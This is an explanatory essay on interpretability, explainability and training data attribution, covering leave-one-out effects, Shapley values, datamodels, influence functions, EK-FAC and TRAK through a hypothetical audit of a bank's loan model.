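# Interpretability versus explainability in AI: can data attribution show which training data drove a model's conclusions?

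## Interpretability, explainability and the question about training data

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training data contributed to a particular output of an AI model. It is one way to investigate why a model produced an output. Another is to ask the model to explain the output, and the text it generates in response is called a self-explanation. Researchers tend to discuss both methods under the headings "interpretability" and "explainability", which have no settled meaning. The two methods yield different kinds of evidence, and neither is a record of what the developers trained the model on.

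Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model reads an applicant's file and writes a rating with a sentence or two of reasons. It rates one applicant a poor risk. An auditor knows that the bank once held a set of medical records that it had no right to use for lending, and wants to find out whether those records drove the rating. Four questions hide in that one, and each needs its own evidence:

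- Were the records in the training data? This concerns the bank's past conduct, and the best evidence is whatever files and logs the bank kept. Where these are missing, an investigator can try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data.
- Did the records make a difference to this rating? Here the auditor has to compare the actual rating with one that nobody has seen, namely the rating from a model trained without the records.
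- What does the model write when someone asks for its reasons? The auditor gets a text, which may or may not match what produced the rating.
- Did the model read the records while it was answering? The software around a model can fetch files and paste them into its input. Text that arrives this way is context data, and it can change an answer without ever having been part of training.

The answers can combine in almost any way. The records may have been in the training data but had no measurable effect on this rating. Or the bank may have kept them out of training, while a search tool added the applicant's hospital file to the model's input. In both cases, the model might write that it relied on income and payment history. The only firm link between the answers is that data left out of training cannot have affected the rating through training, although something derived from the records,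 such as a health score, may have been included instead.

### What training does to a model

The March 2025 draft of *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, a specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines machine learning as optimising a model's parameters so that its behaviour reflects data or experience. In a neural network, most of those parameters are weights, the numbers by which the model multiplies the signals passing from input to output. Large language models are neural networks with billions of weights, which start out as random values.

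Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step the training software feeds the model a batch of examples, such as passages of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. A formula called the loss then scores the error. For a language model the usual loss on one word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that did come next, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Software computes it by backpropagation, working backwards from the error at the output through the earlier layers of the network. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

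new weight = old weight − step size × average gradient over the batch

Developers repeat this process many thousands of times, usually in at least two stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, which uses a very large and general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights with a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The bank in the example might buy a pretrained model and fine-tune it on its own past loans, each with a note of whether the borrower repaid. The medical records could have entered during pretraining, through a leaked hospital database in the supplier's web text, or during fine-tuning, through an extra column in the bank's own files. The bank may have good documentation of its fine-tuning but know almost nothing about the pretraining.

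The update rule also shows why nobody can identify a model's sources just by inspecting the finished weights. Suppose that in one training step, one borrower's file raises a weight by 0.003 and another's lowers it by 0.001. The weight rises by 0.002 and keeps only that total, which countless other pairs of borrowers would also have produced. The next step changes the weight again, by an amount that depends on where all the earlier steps left every other weight. Training ends with a set of values and no record of how each one arose. Developers can log which examples went into which batch, but that log is separate from the model, and they can lose it or never make it. Models sometimes retain a training item closely enough to reproduce it, which is called memorisation. The weights can therefore hold strong traces of a source, but those traces aren't labelled with their origin.

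Context data, unlike training data, does not change the model's weights. A hospital file in the input affects the answer to that input, but has no effect on the next applicant unless the software includes it again. Context data is also far easier to investigate. An auditor can check a saved copy of the input to see whether the file was there, then delete the file, run the model again several times and compare the ratings. The equivalent test for training data requires retraining the model without the records, which is very expensive for a large model. Context data can also become training data if the bank stores its inputs and later fine-tunes the model on them.

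### Two words and several definitions

Research relevant to the auditor's problem defines "interpretability" and "explainability" in conflicting ways. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers routinely claimed interpretability without defining it, and argued that the word covers several distinct ideas, which he sorted into two groups.

Transparency concerns how a model works. The strictest form requires that a person could work through every calculation, given the input and the weights, in a reasonable time. A looser form requires only that each part of the model have a meaning someone can put into words, as when a branch of a decision tree covers patients with blood pressure above 150. Lipton also counted understanding the training algorithm as a form of transparency, for instance through a proof that it always reaches the same solution. Post-hoc explanation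 is information that people extract from a model after training, and it need not reveal how the model works. Examples include written reasons, lists of similar cases, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image where changes would most affect the output. Lipton remarked that if humans are interpretable, it is in this post-hoc sense. A loan officer, for example, can give reasons for a refusal even though nobody can trace every step in the officer's brain.

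Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines the terms differently. An interpretable model is one whose form its designers have constrained so that it is useful to someone or follows what experts know about the domain. An explanation, in the usage she criticises, is a second model that imitates a black box, meaning a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Her main example of an interpretable model is a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and number of previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that draws on more than 130 factors. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, makes much the same distinction between "glass box" models and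 techniques for analysing black boxes.

Rudin argues that a simple imitation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it perfectly could replace it. She adds that even an imitation with nearly identical predictions may reach them in a different way. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the imitation could depend on race even though COMPAS never took it as an input. The auditor could make the same mistake. An imitation of the loan model might predict its ratings rather well from applicants' medical histories, because illness and missed payments often go together, even if the loan model had never been given any medical records.

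Rudin's remedy would not answer the auditor's question, though. A person can read all three of her rules without knowing whose records set the cut-off at age 20 or at three previous offences. The model's small size does help. The software found those rules in under a minute, so an investigator could delete some records, run it again and see whether the rules changed. That advantage comes from quick retraining, so a readable model that took months to train would not offer it.

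The American standards agency NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the two words something close to the opposite sense. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability to the meaning of its output given what the system is for. Explainability answers "how" a decision came about and interpretability answers "why". (NIST is revising the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), so the wording may change.)

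Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, gave the reasoning behind this split and an example similar to the bank's. An algorithm recommends turning down a rental applicant. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the applicant by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An analyst explains the output, in Broniatowski's sense, by using the coefficients and the applicant's values to show that the probability falls below the threshold. Someone interprets it by pointing out that the applicant has no rental history, which landlords see as a risk, and should build one up. So the readable coefficients that would make a small model "interpretable" for Rudin are, for Broniatowski, what an analyst uses to produce an "explanation".

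The disagreement is greater for methods that point to training data. Suppose the bank uses a much simpler loan model, which finds the past borrowers most similar to the applicant, counts how many of them repaid, and prints their files next to the rating. Broniatowski treats a similar case as explanation, in which an algorithm rejects a job applicant because the applicant compares badly with reference candidates selected from the training data. The others would label the printed list as follows:

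| Source | Label for the list of similar borrowers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Part of an interpretable model | She counts case-based reasoning among the forms an interpretable model can take |
| Lipton | Post-hoc explanation | He puts explanation by example, and work on case-based reasoning, under this heading |
| Broniatowski | Explanation | The list describes how the rating came about |
| NIST | An aid to transparency and accountability | The framework deals with attributing decisions to subsets of training data there, apart from explainability and interpretability |

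These authors would agree on what the loan model does and what it prints, and differ only over terminology. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that there are no broadly agreed definitions yet and that his own conventions may contradict other work. He reserves "transparency" for how people design, test and govern a system, and "traceability" for the evidence an audit needs, including the datasets. ISO/IEC also acknowledge the inconsistency in the draft quoted above, where they use "explainability" as an umbrella term. They published the final specification in September 2025.

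Despite the confusion over terms, that draft makes a useful distinction between a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, and a "justification", which is information sufficient to support the decision, whether or not it affected it. Either can form the content of an explanation, so by that standard the bank's model could produce a good explanation that cites irregular income even if irregular income had nothing to do with the rating. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by making accuracy a separate requirement, since a system can give reasons that its audience understands but that don't reflect how it reached its output. Much of the literature uses the term "faithfulness" for this match between an explanation and what produced the output.

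Here, interpretability means finding out by outside measurement what in a model or its training produced an output. Explainability means a system's ability to give people an account of its output that they can understand. Neither usage is standard, so the narrower terms "training data attribution" and "self-explanation" are safer where precision matters.

### Where training data attribution fits

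Some methods of outside measurement identify the input features, or parts of the application, that mattered. Rudin's example is a notice telling an applicant that the loan would have been approved with $1,000 less debt. American credit rules similarly require a lender to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", in a passage Broniatowski quotes. Other methods try to establish which internal mechanisms, or computations inside the network, carried information from the application to the rating. Training data attribution examines the training examples that gave the network's weights their values.

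An excellent answer to one kind of question can leave the others unanswered. Suppose the bank's model learned from the medical records that people who start buying certain medicines often fall behind on their loans a year later. The applicant's file contains no medical records, only bank statements showing payments to a pharmacy. A method that points to input features would correctly pick out those payments, but the auditor would still not know that the model had learned how to interpret them from records the bank was forbidden to use.

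## What it means for training data to drive an output

The leave-one-out effect of the medical records is the difference between the applicant's actual rating and the rating from a model trained without those records. Most training data attribution methods are designed to estimate this effect or a closely related quantity, so any ambiguity in its definition affects them too.

### The leave-one-out effect

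For a single training example, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, define the effect as a change in loss:

effect = loss on the output after training without the example − loss on the output after training on everything

A positive effect means the output is less likely without the example. Suppose the bank's model gives "poor risk" a probability of 0.70, and a model retrained without the medical records gives it 0.60. The losses are about 0.36 and 0.51, so the effect is about 0.15. The auditor could also subtract the probabilities and report a difference of 0.10.

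The number depends on the unit of data, meaning what the auditor removes. "The records" could be one patient's file, all the files, every copy of every file, or the files plus any health scores computed from them. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that units in the literature range from single tokens (words or fragments of words) to whole datasets. Removing one patient's file may leave the rating unchanged even when removing all the files changes it.

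Whether training data drove an output also depends on what counts as the output. If the model writes whichever of two ratings is more probable, a fall in that rating's probability from 0.70 to 0.60 doesn't change the rating it writes, but a smaller fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. If the output is a paragraph of reasons, the auditor also has to decide whether a change of wording counts as a change in the output, because a retrained model might express the same reasons in different words.

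The effect of training data is measured with the prompt held fixed, so an effect on one applicant's rating may not hold for the next applicant. Training software also sets the starting weights and the order of the examples at random, using a generator whose starting value is called the seed. Reusing the original seed and averaging over many seeds are different experiments, and the auditor can run either.

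The result also depends on where retraining starts. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how much each artistic style in the training data contributed to a generated picture. Retraining a large image generator from scratch for every style would have taken too much computation, so they started from the same pretrained model each time and repeated only the later training, leaving out one style. Anything the model had learned about that style in pretraining was present in both versions, so comparing them could not reveal its effect. A bank that repeated only its fine-tuning would likewise miss the influence of a hospital database in the web text its supplier used for pretraining.

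### When two documents each suffice

Suppose a model answers a factual question correctly. Documents A and B both contain the fact, and either would have been enough to teach it. Document C is about something else. Score the output 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model trained on all three documents scores 1, and so does a model trained on any two of them, so each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero. A model trained with neither A nor B scores 0.

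This is overdetermination, and it makes the leave-one-out effect a poor account of where the model got the fact, since A and B come out looking just like C. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed a measure that treats them differently. They borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, and called their version Data Shapley. Imagine adding the documents one at a time and retraining after each addition. A document earns the change in score at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average earnings over all possible orders:

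| Order of arrival | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **1/2** | **0** |

Ghorbani and Zou's formula gives the same values using subsets. For each subset of the other documents, it divides the change in score when A joins by the number of subsets of that size. It then adds up the results and divides by the total number of documents. A adds 1 to the empty set, 0 to {B}, 1 to {C} and 0 to {B, C}. There is one subset of size zero, two of size one and one of size two, so A's value is (1/1 + 0/2 + 1/2 + 0/1) / 3 = 1/2. Deng and colleagues point out that the leave-one-out effect is the same kind of average, with all the weight on the subset that contains every other document.

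Ghorbani and Zou give three conditions for a fair valuation. Data that never changes the score gets zero value, two data points that always contribute equally get equal value, and if the score is a sum of several scores, the values add up in the same way. Leave-one-out meets all three, although Ghorbani and Zou write that it doesn't. Deng and colleagues include a fourth condition, that the values add up to the score of the full dataset, and leave-one-out fails it. In the example, the values add up to 0, but the model scores 1.

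A fair share of the credit is a bad guide to what removal would do, though. Compare the example with one in which the model needs both documents, perhaps because A names the active ingredient of a drug and B gives that ingredient's side effects:

| Measure | A or B suffices | A and B both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
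| Shapley values of A and B | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Shapley values alone cannot distinguish these situations, even though deleting A destroys the answer in only one of them. A document's Shapley value can also change when the document itself has not. If a third document containing the fact is added to the dataset, A's share drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

Shapley values are useful for dividing a payment among data suppliers, and leave-one-out effects are useful for deciding whether to delete a document. Neither measure shows whether A was a cause of the answer. A more informative test is to remove B and check whether the answer then depends on A.

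### From "no effect" to "not responsible"

Suppose the bank's model could have learned what pharmacy payments signal from either of two sources: the leaked hospital database in the supplier's web text, or an extra column of medical data in the bank's own files. The bank retrains the model without the column, gets the same rating, and argues:

1. Without the column, the rating would have been the same.
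2. If the rating would have been the same without the column, the column made no difference to it.
3. Data that made no difference to a rating was not responsible for it.
4. So the column was not responsible for the rating.

The same steps rule out the hospital database as the source. The bank's model learned from medical records, but the bank can't trace the model's output to any of them this way.

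Philosophers of causation have long used cases like this against the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. Two marksmen fire at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. The victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, yet few people conclude that neither marksman killed anyone. The objection is to the second premise, which tests for a difference only in the case where the other marksman still fires.

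One alternative comes from the structural-model approach to causation, which *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) cites when discussing accountability for AI systems. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed, roughly, that an event is a cause if the effect would depend on it under some permissible change to the other circumstances. Without the hospital database, the rating would depend on the column, so the column counts as a cause. Hana Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on the event. The column's responsibility is therefore 1/2. If the model had needed both sources, each would get 1, so this measure distinguishes two situations that Shapley values score the same. However, each source's score shrinks quickly as the number of sufficient sources grows, falling to 1/100 when there are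 a hundred.

The bank could accept the objection and reply that the two sources were responsible jointly but not individually. That position is coherent, but if investigators tested one source at a time, a bank could keep a second copy of any data it should not have had and avoid blame for using it.

The order of training can make leave-one-out effects more misleading, through what philosophers call preemption. Suppose examples A and B teach the same fact, and the model learns it from A first. By the time the model reaches B, it already gives the right words a probability near 1, so the loss on B is close to zero and B hardly changes the weights. The model learned the fact almost entirely from A, but A's leave-one-out effect is still zero because the model would have learned the fact from B if A had been missing.

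This problem is hardest for an auditor when the second source is lawful. Ordinary repayment histories might have taught the model the same link between pharmacy payments and missed instalments. Removing every medical record would then leave the rating unchanged, which settles the matter if the legal question is whether the applicant would have been rated differently without those records. If the question is instead whether the model learned from them, leave-one-out retraining can't answer it, because the model may have learned from the records even though removing them doesn't change the rating.

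### Group effects and datamodels

Removing all the suspect data at once accounts for duplicates if the investigator knows which data belong in the group. The group effect need not equal the sum of the individual effects. The group effect is 1 whether the model needs both A and B or either one suffices, but the individual effects add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Murata and colleagues give this as a reason not to score a style by summing the scores of its pictures, since groups interact through representations they share inside the network.

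Often the investigator doesn't know the group. Finding the most influential set of a given size means comparing every set of that size, and a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, which is to assume that effects add up and choose the examples with the highest individual scores. If those are leave-one-out scores, the shortcut fails in the example above because A, B and C all score zero, so the ranking doesn't show that A and B together are decisive.

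Datamodels get at group effects by brute force. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using a different random half of its 50,000 training images each time. (One classifier took 17 seconds to train, which is why this was possible at all.) For each test image they recorded how strongly every classifier favoured the correct label over the best wrong one. They then fitted a formula to those results:

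predicted output = baseline + sum of the weights of the training images included

Each training image has one fixed weight for a given test image, and the fitting procedure pushes most weights towards zero. On new random halves of the training data, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of freshly trained classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to choose which training images to remove. For around half of the 300 test images they examined, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images would make new classifiers get the test image wrong on average. For a fifth of them, the estimate was under 40. They confirmed over 90% of these estimates by retraining. So a prediction can depend heavily on half a percent of the training data.

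The additive formula does not fit cases of overdetermination well. Its best fit to the four possible combinations of A and B is a baseline of 1/4 plus 1/2 for each document, which predicts 1.25 with both documents, 0.75 with only one and 0.25 with neither. It correctly predicts that removing both documents lowers the output by 1, but it also predicts that removing A alone lowers the output by 1/2, when the true loss is zero.

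An exact formula needs a term for the overlap: A + B − A×B, where each letter is 1 if the document is present and 0 if not. The number of possible overlap terms grows very quickly with the number of documents. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) use a compact mathematical representation that can hold many such terms at once. They tested it on small models that had to chain three additions, such as 2 + 4 + 7 + 3. The training data came in 24 groups, some redundant and some useful only in combination. One version of their method, fitted to the results of training on 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets, cut the prediction error by 89% compared with an additive datamodel. However, they had designed that task to contain strong interactions. When they instead fine-tuned a model on factual associations, the share of variation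 that the datamodel explained rose only from 0.579 to 0.668. The additive formula is therefore a tolerable approximation in some realistic settings, but it is least reliable for the redundant data that makes attribution contentious.

### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned this way of predicting outputs into a test for any attribution method. The tester draws random subsets of the training data and retrains a model on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in it. The test result, called the linear datamodeling score, measures how closely the order of these predictions matches the order of the retrained models' outputs.

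As an invented example, suppose a method gives four loan files W, X, Y and Z scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for their contribution to a "poor risk" rating. The tester retrains on four different pairs of files:

| Files kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability of "poor risk" after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | 6 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| W, Z | 4 | 2 | 0.62 | 3 |
| X, Y | 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 2 |
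| Y, Z | 1 | 4 | 0.35 | 4 |

The score is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks. The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 2, and the formula for four items gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. A score of 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly, and a score of 0 would mean that they have no relationship. Park and colleagues suggest retraining 100 to 500 models for a real test and averaging the score over many outputs.

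Because the score depends only on the order of the predictions, a method could score 1 while predicting changes ten times too large. The test also removes many random examples at once, so a high score is good evidence that the method can predict the effect of bulk changes to the data, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the effect of any one document.

### Randomness in training

Retraining on identical data also gives a different model each time, unless someone fixes the seed and everything else that varies. Suppose the probability of "poor risk" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, and one borrower's record has a true average effect of 0.005. The auditor would need about 288 training runs with the record and 288 without it for the effect to reach twice its standard error.

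Nguyen and colleagues measured how often this noise hides the effect of a single example. They used very small datasets so that they could test every pairing of a training image with a test image, which gave 135,000 pairs from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 250,000 from CIFAR-10. For each condition they trained from ten random starts and used five late snapshots of each run. They computed a p-value for each pair, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the true average were zero. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The mean p-value was 0.331 for MNIST and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. When they fixed the starting weights and varied only the order of the data, the means fell to 0.025 and 0.487.

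A high p-value doesn't prove that an example had no effect, and more runs would have detected smaller effects. But these training sets contained only 150 and 500 images, so a single image should matter far more than one document among billions. Model size also seemed to matter. On the digits, with only the data order varying, replacing the smallest network with a more complex one raised the mean p-value from 0.025 to 0.786. Nguyen and colleagues still found some pairs with stable effects, and recommend trusting attribution only for those.

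Larger changes to the data are easier to detect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variance that comes from randomness with the variance that comes from training on different random subsets. The median ratio was 3.43 for CIFAR-10, but only 0.19 and 0.39 in two tests with the language models BERT and GPT-2. So for the language models, the choice of subset mattered more than luck. Noise also drags down the measured score of a good attribution method:

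measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ratio / runs per subset)

At the CIFAR-10 ratio, a perfect method's measured correlation would be 0.48 using one run per subset and 0.77 using five. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Some low scores in earlier research may therefore reflect noisy retraining as well as bad methods.

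Averaging over training runs can hide some of an example's effects. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that we should compare the whole spread of outputs from training with and without the example. In a small curve-fitting task, they found that removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, a borrower's record could leave the average rating unchanged but still affect how much the rating depends on chance.

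The auditor, however, has one model to investigate. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes how a newly trained model would behave on average from how this specific model would have behaved with the same starting weights and data order. Keeping both fixed removes the noise they add between training runs. When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% portions of the data under these conditions, their estimates reached linear datamodeling scores of 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights.

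That is closer to what the auditor wants to know, but it has drawbacks. An effect that appears with one seed and disappears with most others is real for that model, but it depends as much on the seed as on the record. The calculation also requires the original starting weights and data order, which the bank may not have saved.

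## How influence is estimated without retraining

Leave-one-out retraining takes at least one new training run for every unit of data an auditor wants to test. An influence function is a formula that uses the existing model's gradients to estimate the effect of removing that data. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to find single observations that distorted a fitted line. Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

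### Deriving the formula

The formula uses both the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each weight, and the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. For each pair of weights, the Hessian gives the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as the other weight changes.

Suppose training on n examples has found the weights θ* with the lowest possible average loss, R. The slope of R is zero there because the examples' gradients cancel out: some examples pull a weight up, others pull it down, and the pulls balance. Each example accounts for 1/n of the average. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

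R(θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Choosing ε = −1/n cancels the example's share, which is the same as removing it. The lowest point shifts by an amount Δ, which Koh and Liang derive as follows:

1. The slope is zero at the new lowest point too, so the gradient of R plus ε times the gradient of L must equal zero there.
2. For a short move, each gradient at the new point is roughly its old value plus the curvature times Δ. The old gradient of R was zero, which leaves ε × g + (H + ε × h) × Δ ≈ 0. Here g is the gradient of the loss on z, H is the Hessian of R, and h is the Hessian of the loss on z alone.
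3. Both ε and Δ are small, so their product is tiny. Dropping the term with h and solving gives Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × g.

Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimate:

change in weights on removal ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, is the matrix version of dividing by the curvature. Removing a training example can move the weights a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. It moves them little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small shift there would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

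An auditor cares about an output, such as the probability of "poor risk", more than about the weights. The last step is therefore to multiply the change in each weight by the rate at which the output responds to that weight, and add up the results:

change in output ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of output) · H⁻¹ · g

The difficult part, the output's gradient times H⁻¹, is the same for every training example. Software can compute it once per output and then combine it with each example's gradient, which takes much less computation than retraining for each example.

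### A case by hand

A simple example is a model with a single weight, θ, which is also its prediction. It learns from the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on each number z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The best prediction is the mean, 5. At θ = 5, the gradients θ − z are 3, 1 and −4, which add up to zero. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so H = 1.

If 9 is removed, the formula gives an estimated change of (1/3) × 1 × (−4) = −1.33, which would make the new prediction 3.67. The actual new prediction is 3, the mean of 2 and 4, so the true change is −2.

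The error comes entirely from the term dropped in the third step. With ε = −1/3, the full curvature H + ε × h is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and dividing −1.33 by 2/3 gives the true change, −2. The formula instead uses the curvature from all three numbers, although only two remain after the removal. With n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change: 67% for three numbers, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. This particular error hardly matters when removing one document among millions, but it is large when an auditor wants to remove a third of the data.

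The formula also works well on larger models that meet its assumptions. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and found that the estimated changes closely matched the actual changes for the 500 most influential images.

Another test used a logistic regression trained to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after 20 of the 24 children had been deleted from the training data. Three of the remaining four had returned, so the model wrongly classified many children in the test set. Inspecting the weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But for a child the model got wrong, each of the four children left in the training data had an estimated influence 30 to 40 times that of the next most influential patient.

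### What the estimate measures in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian has an inverse. Deep networks usually violate all of these assumptions. Many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and developers often stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. The curvature is negative in some directions and zero in others, where inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the classical formula is undefined under these conditions.

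To fix this, practitioners replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that treats the network's outputs as linear functions of its weights and so never has negative curvature. They also add a small positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, which shrinks the estimate. In the example above, λ = 1 would double the curvature and halve the estimated change to −0.67.

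Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula estimates. They split its disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes small movements from the finished weights, whereas real retraining starts afresh and may end somewhere else.
- Damping keeps the weights close to their current values.
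- Training stopped before the lowest point, so some of the change after retraining comes from further training and has nothing to do with the missing example.
- The formula treats a curved relationship as a straight line.
- Software can only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement in every network they tested. They therefore proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It describes the weights that minimise

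mismatch with the current model's predictions − ε × loss on the example + (λ/2) × squared distance from the current weights

A formula called the Bregman divergence measures the mismatch, averaged over the training data. So the PBRF describes what happens when someone pushes the finished model to do worse on one example while keeping its weights and other predictions roughly unchanged.

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the formula's estimates of the change in test loss with three versions of the true answer. These are the correlations for networks trained on MNIST:

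| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continued training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions is a small sample, and chance variation between training runs can easily exceed the effect of one image, so the low numbers may partly reflect a noisy comparison. Even so, they differ sharply from the last column. That difference also matters for interpreting an earlier success. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training, but their "retraining" continued for 30,000 steps from the weights they already had instead of starting again.

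Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That seems right for an auditor who wants a list of records to look at. The PBRF is much less helpful to one who must say what rating the applicant would have received from a model trained without the medical records, because it does not describe such a model. Readers also need to check what a method's accuracy is measured against. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, judges its estimates against the PBRF, so good results there do not imply agreement with retraining.

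### Making the calculation affordable

A model with two billion weights has a Hessian with four billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoided constructing the full matrix by using a procedure that multiplies a vector by the Hessian in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. They repeated this procedure until the result stabilized, which can take thousands of repetitions for large models.

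*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a shortcut called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent, so each layer has its own block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that block using two tables of a million entries each. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC uses these tables to find the main directions of curvature, then measures the curvature in each direction separately.

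Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC matched the repeated procedure's accuracy, measured against the PBRF, and was orders of magnitude faster. They used it on models with up to 52 billion weights, though only on the weights in one type of layer. They caution that it probably misses large reorganisations inside a network during training, because it describes only small changes around the finished weights. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses EK-FAC to speed up the repeated procedure.

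TRAK, the method for which Park and colleagues devised the linear datamodeling score, shrinks the gradients instead. It first replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its finished weights, which turns the problem into logistic regression. The inputs to that regression are gradients with millions or billions of entries. TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers, a step that roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. The score for a training example is then

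(compressed gradient of output) · (curvature of compressed gradients)⁻¹ · (compressed gradient of example) × (1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the example's correct answer. An example that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 therefore gets a factor of only 0.01.

TRAK averages the components of this score over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Averaging reduces differences caused by the random seed. Park and colleagues also meant it to help with duplicates. If a document has two copies, some of the models will have been trained on only one, and that copy's effect can show up. In their tests, TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

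*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the method mathematically and finds that compressing gradients by a factor of 100 also shrinks the scores of influential examples by a factor of about 100. The scores of unrelated examples may shrink by only a factor of 10, the square root of 100, so heavy compression can make the influential examples harder for an auditor to pick out.

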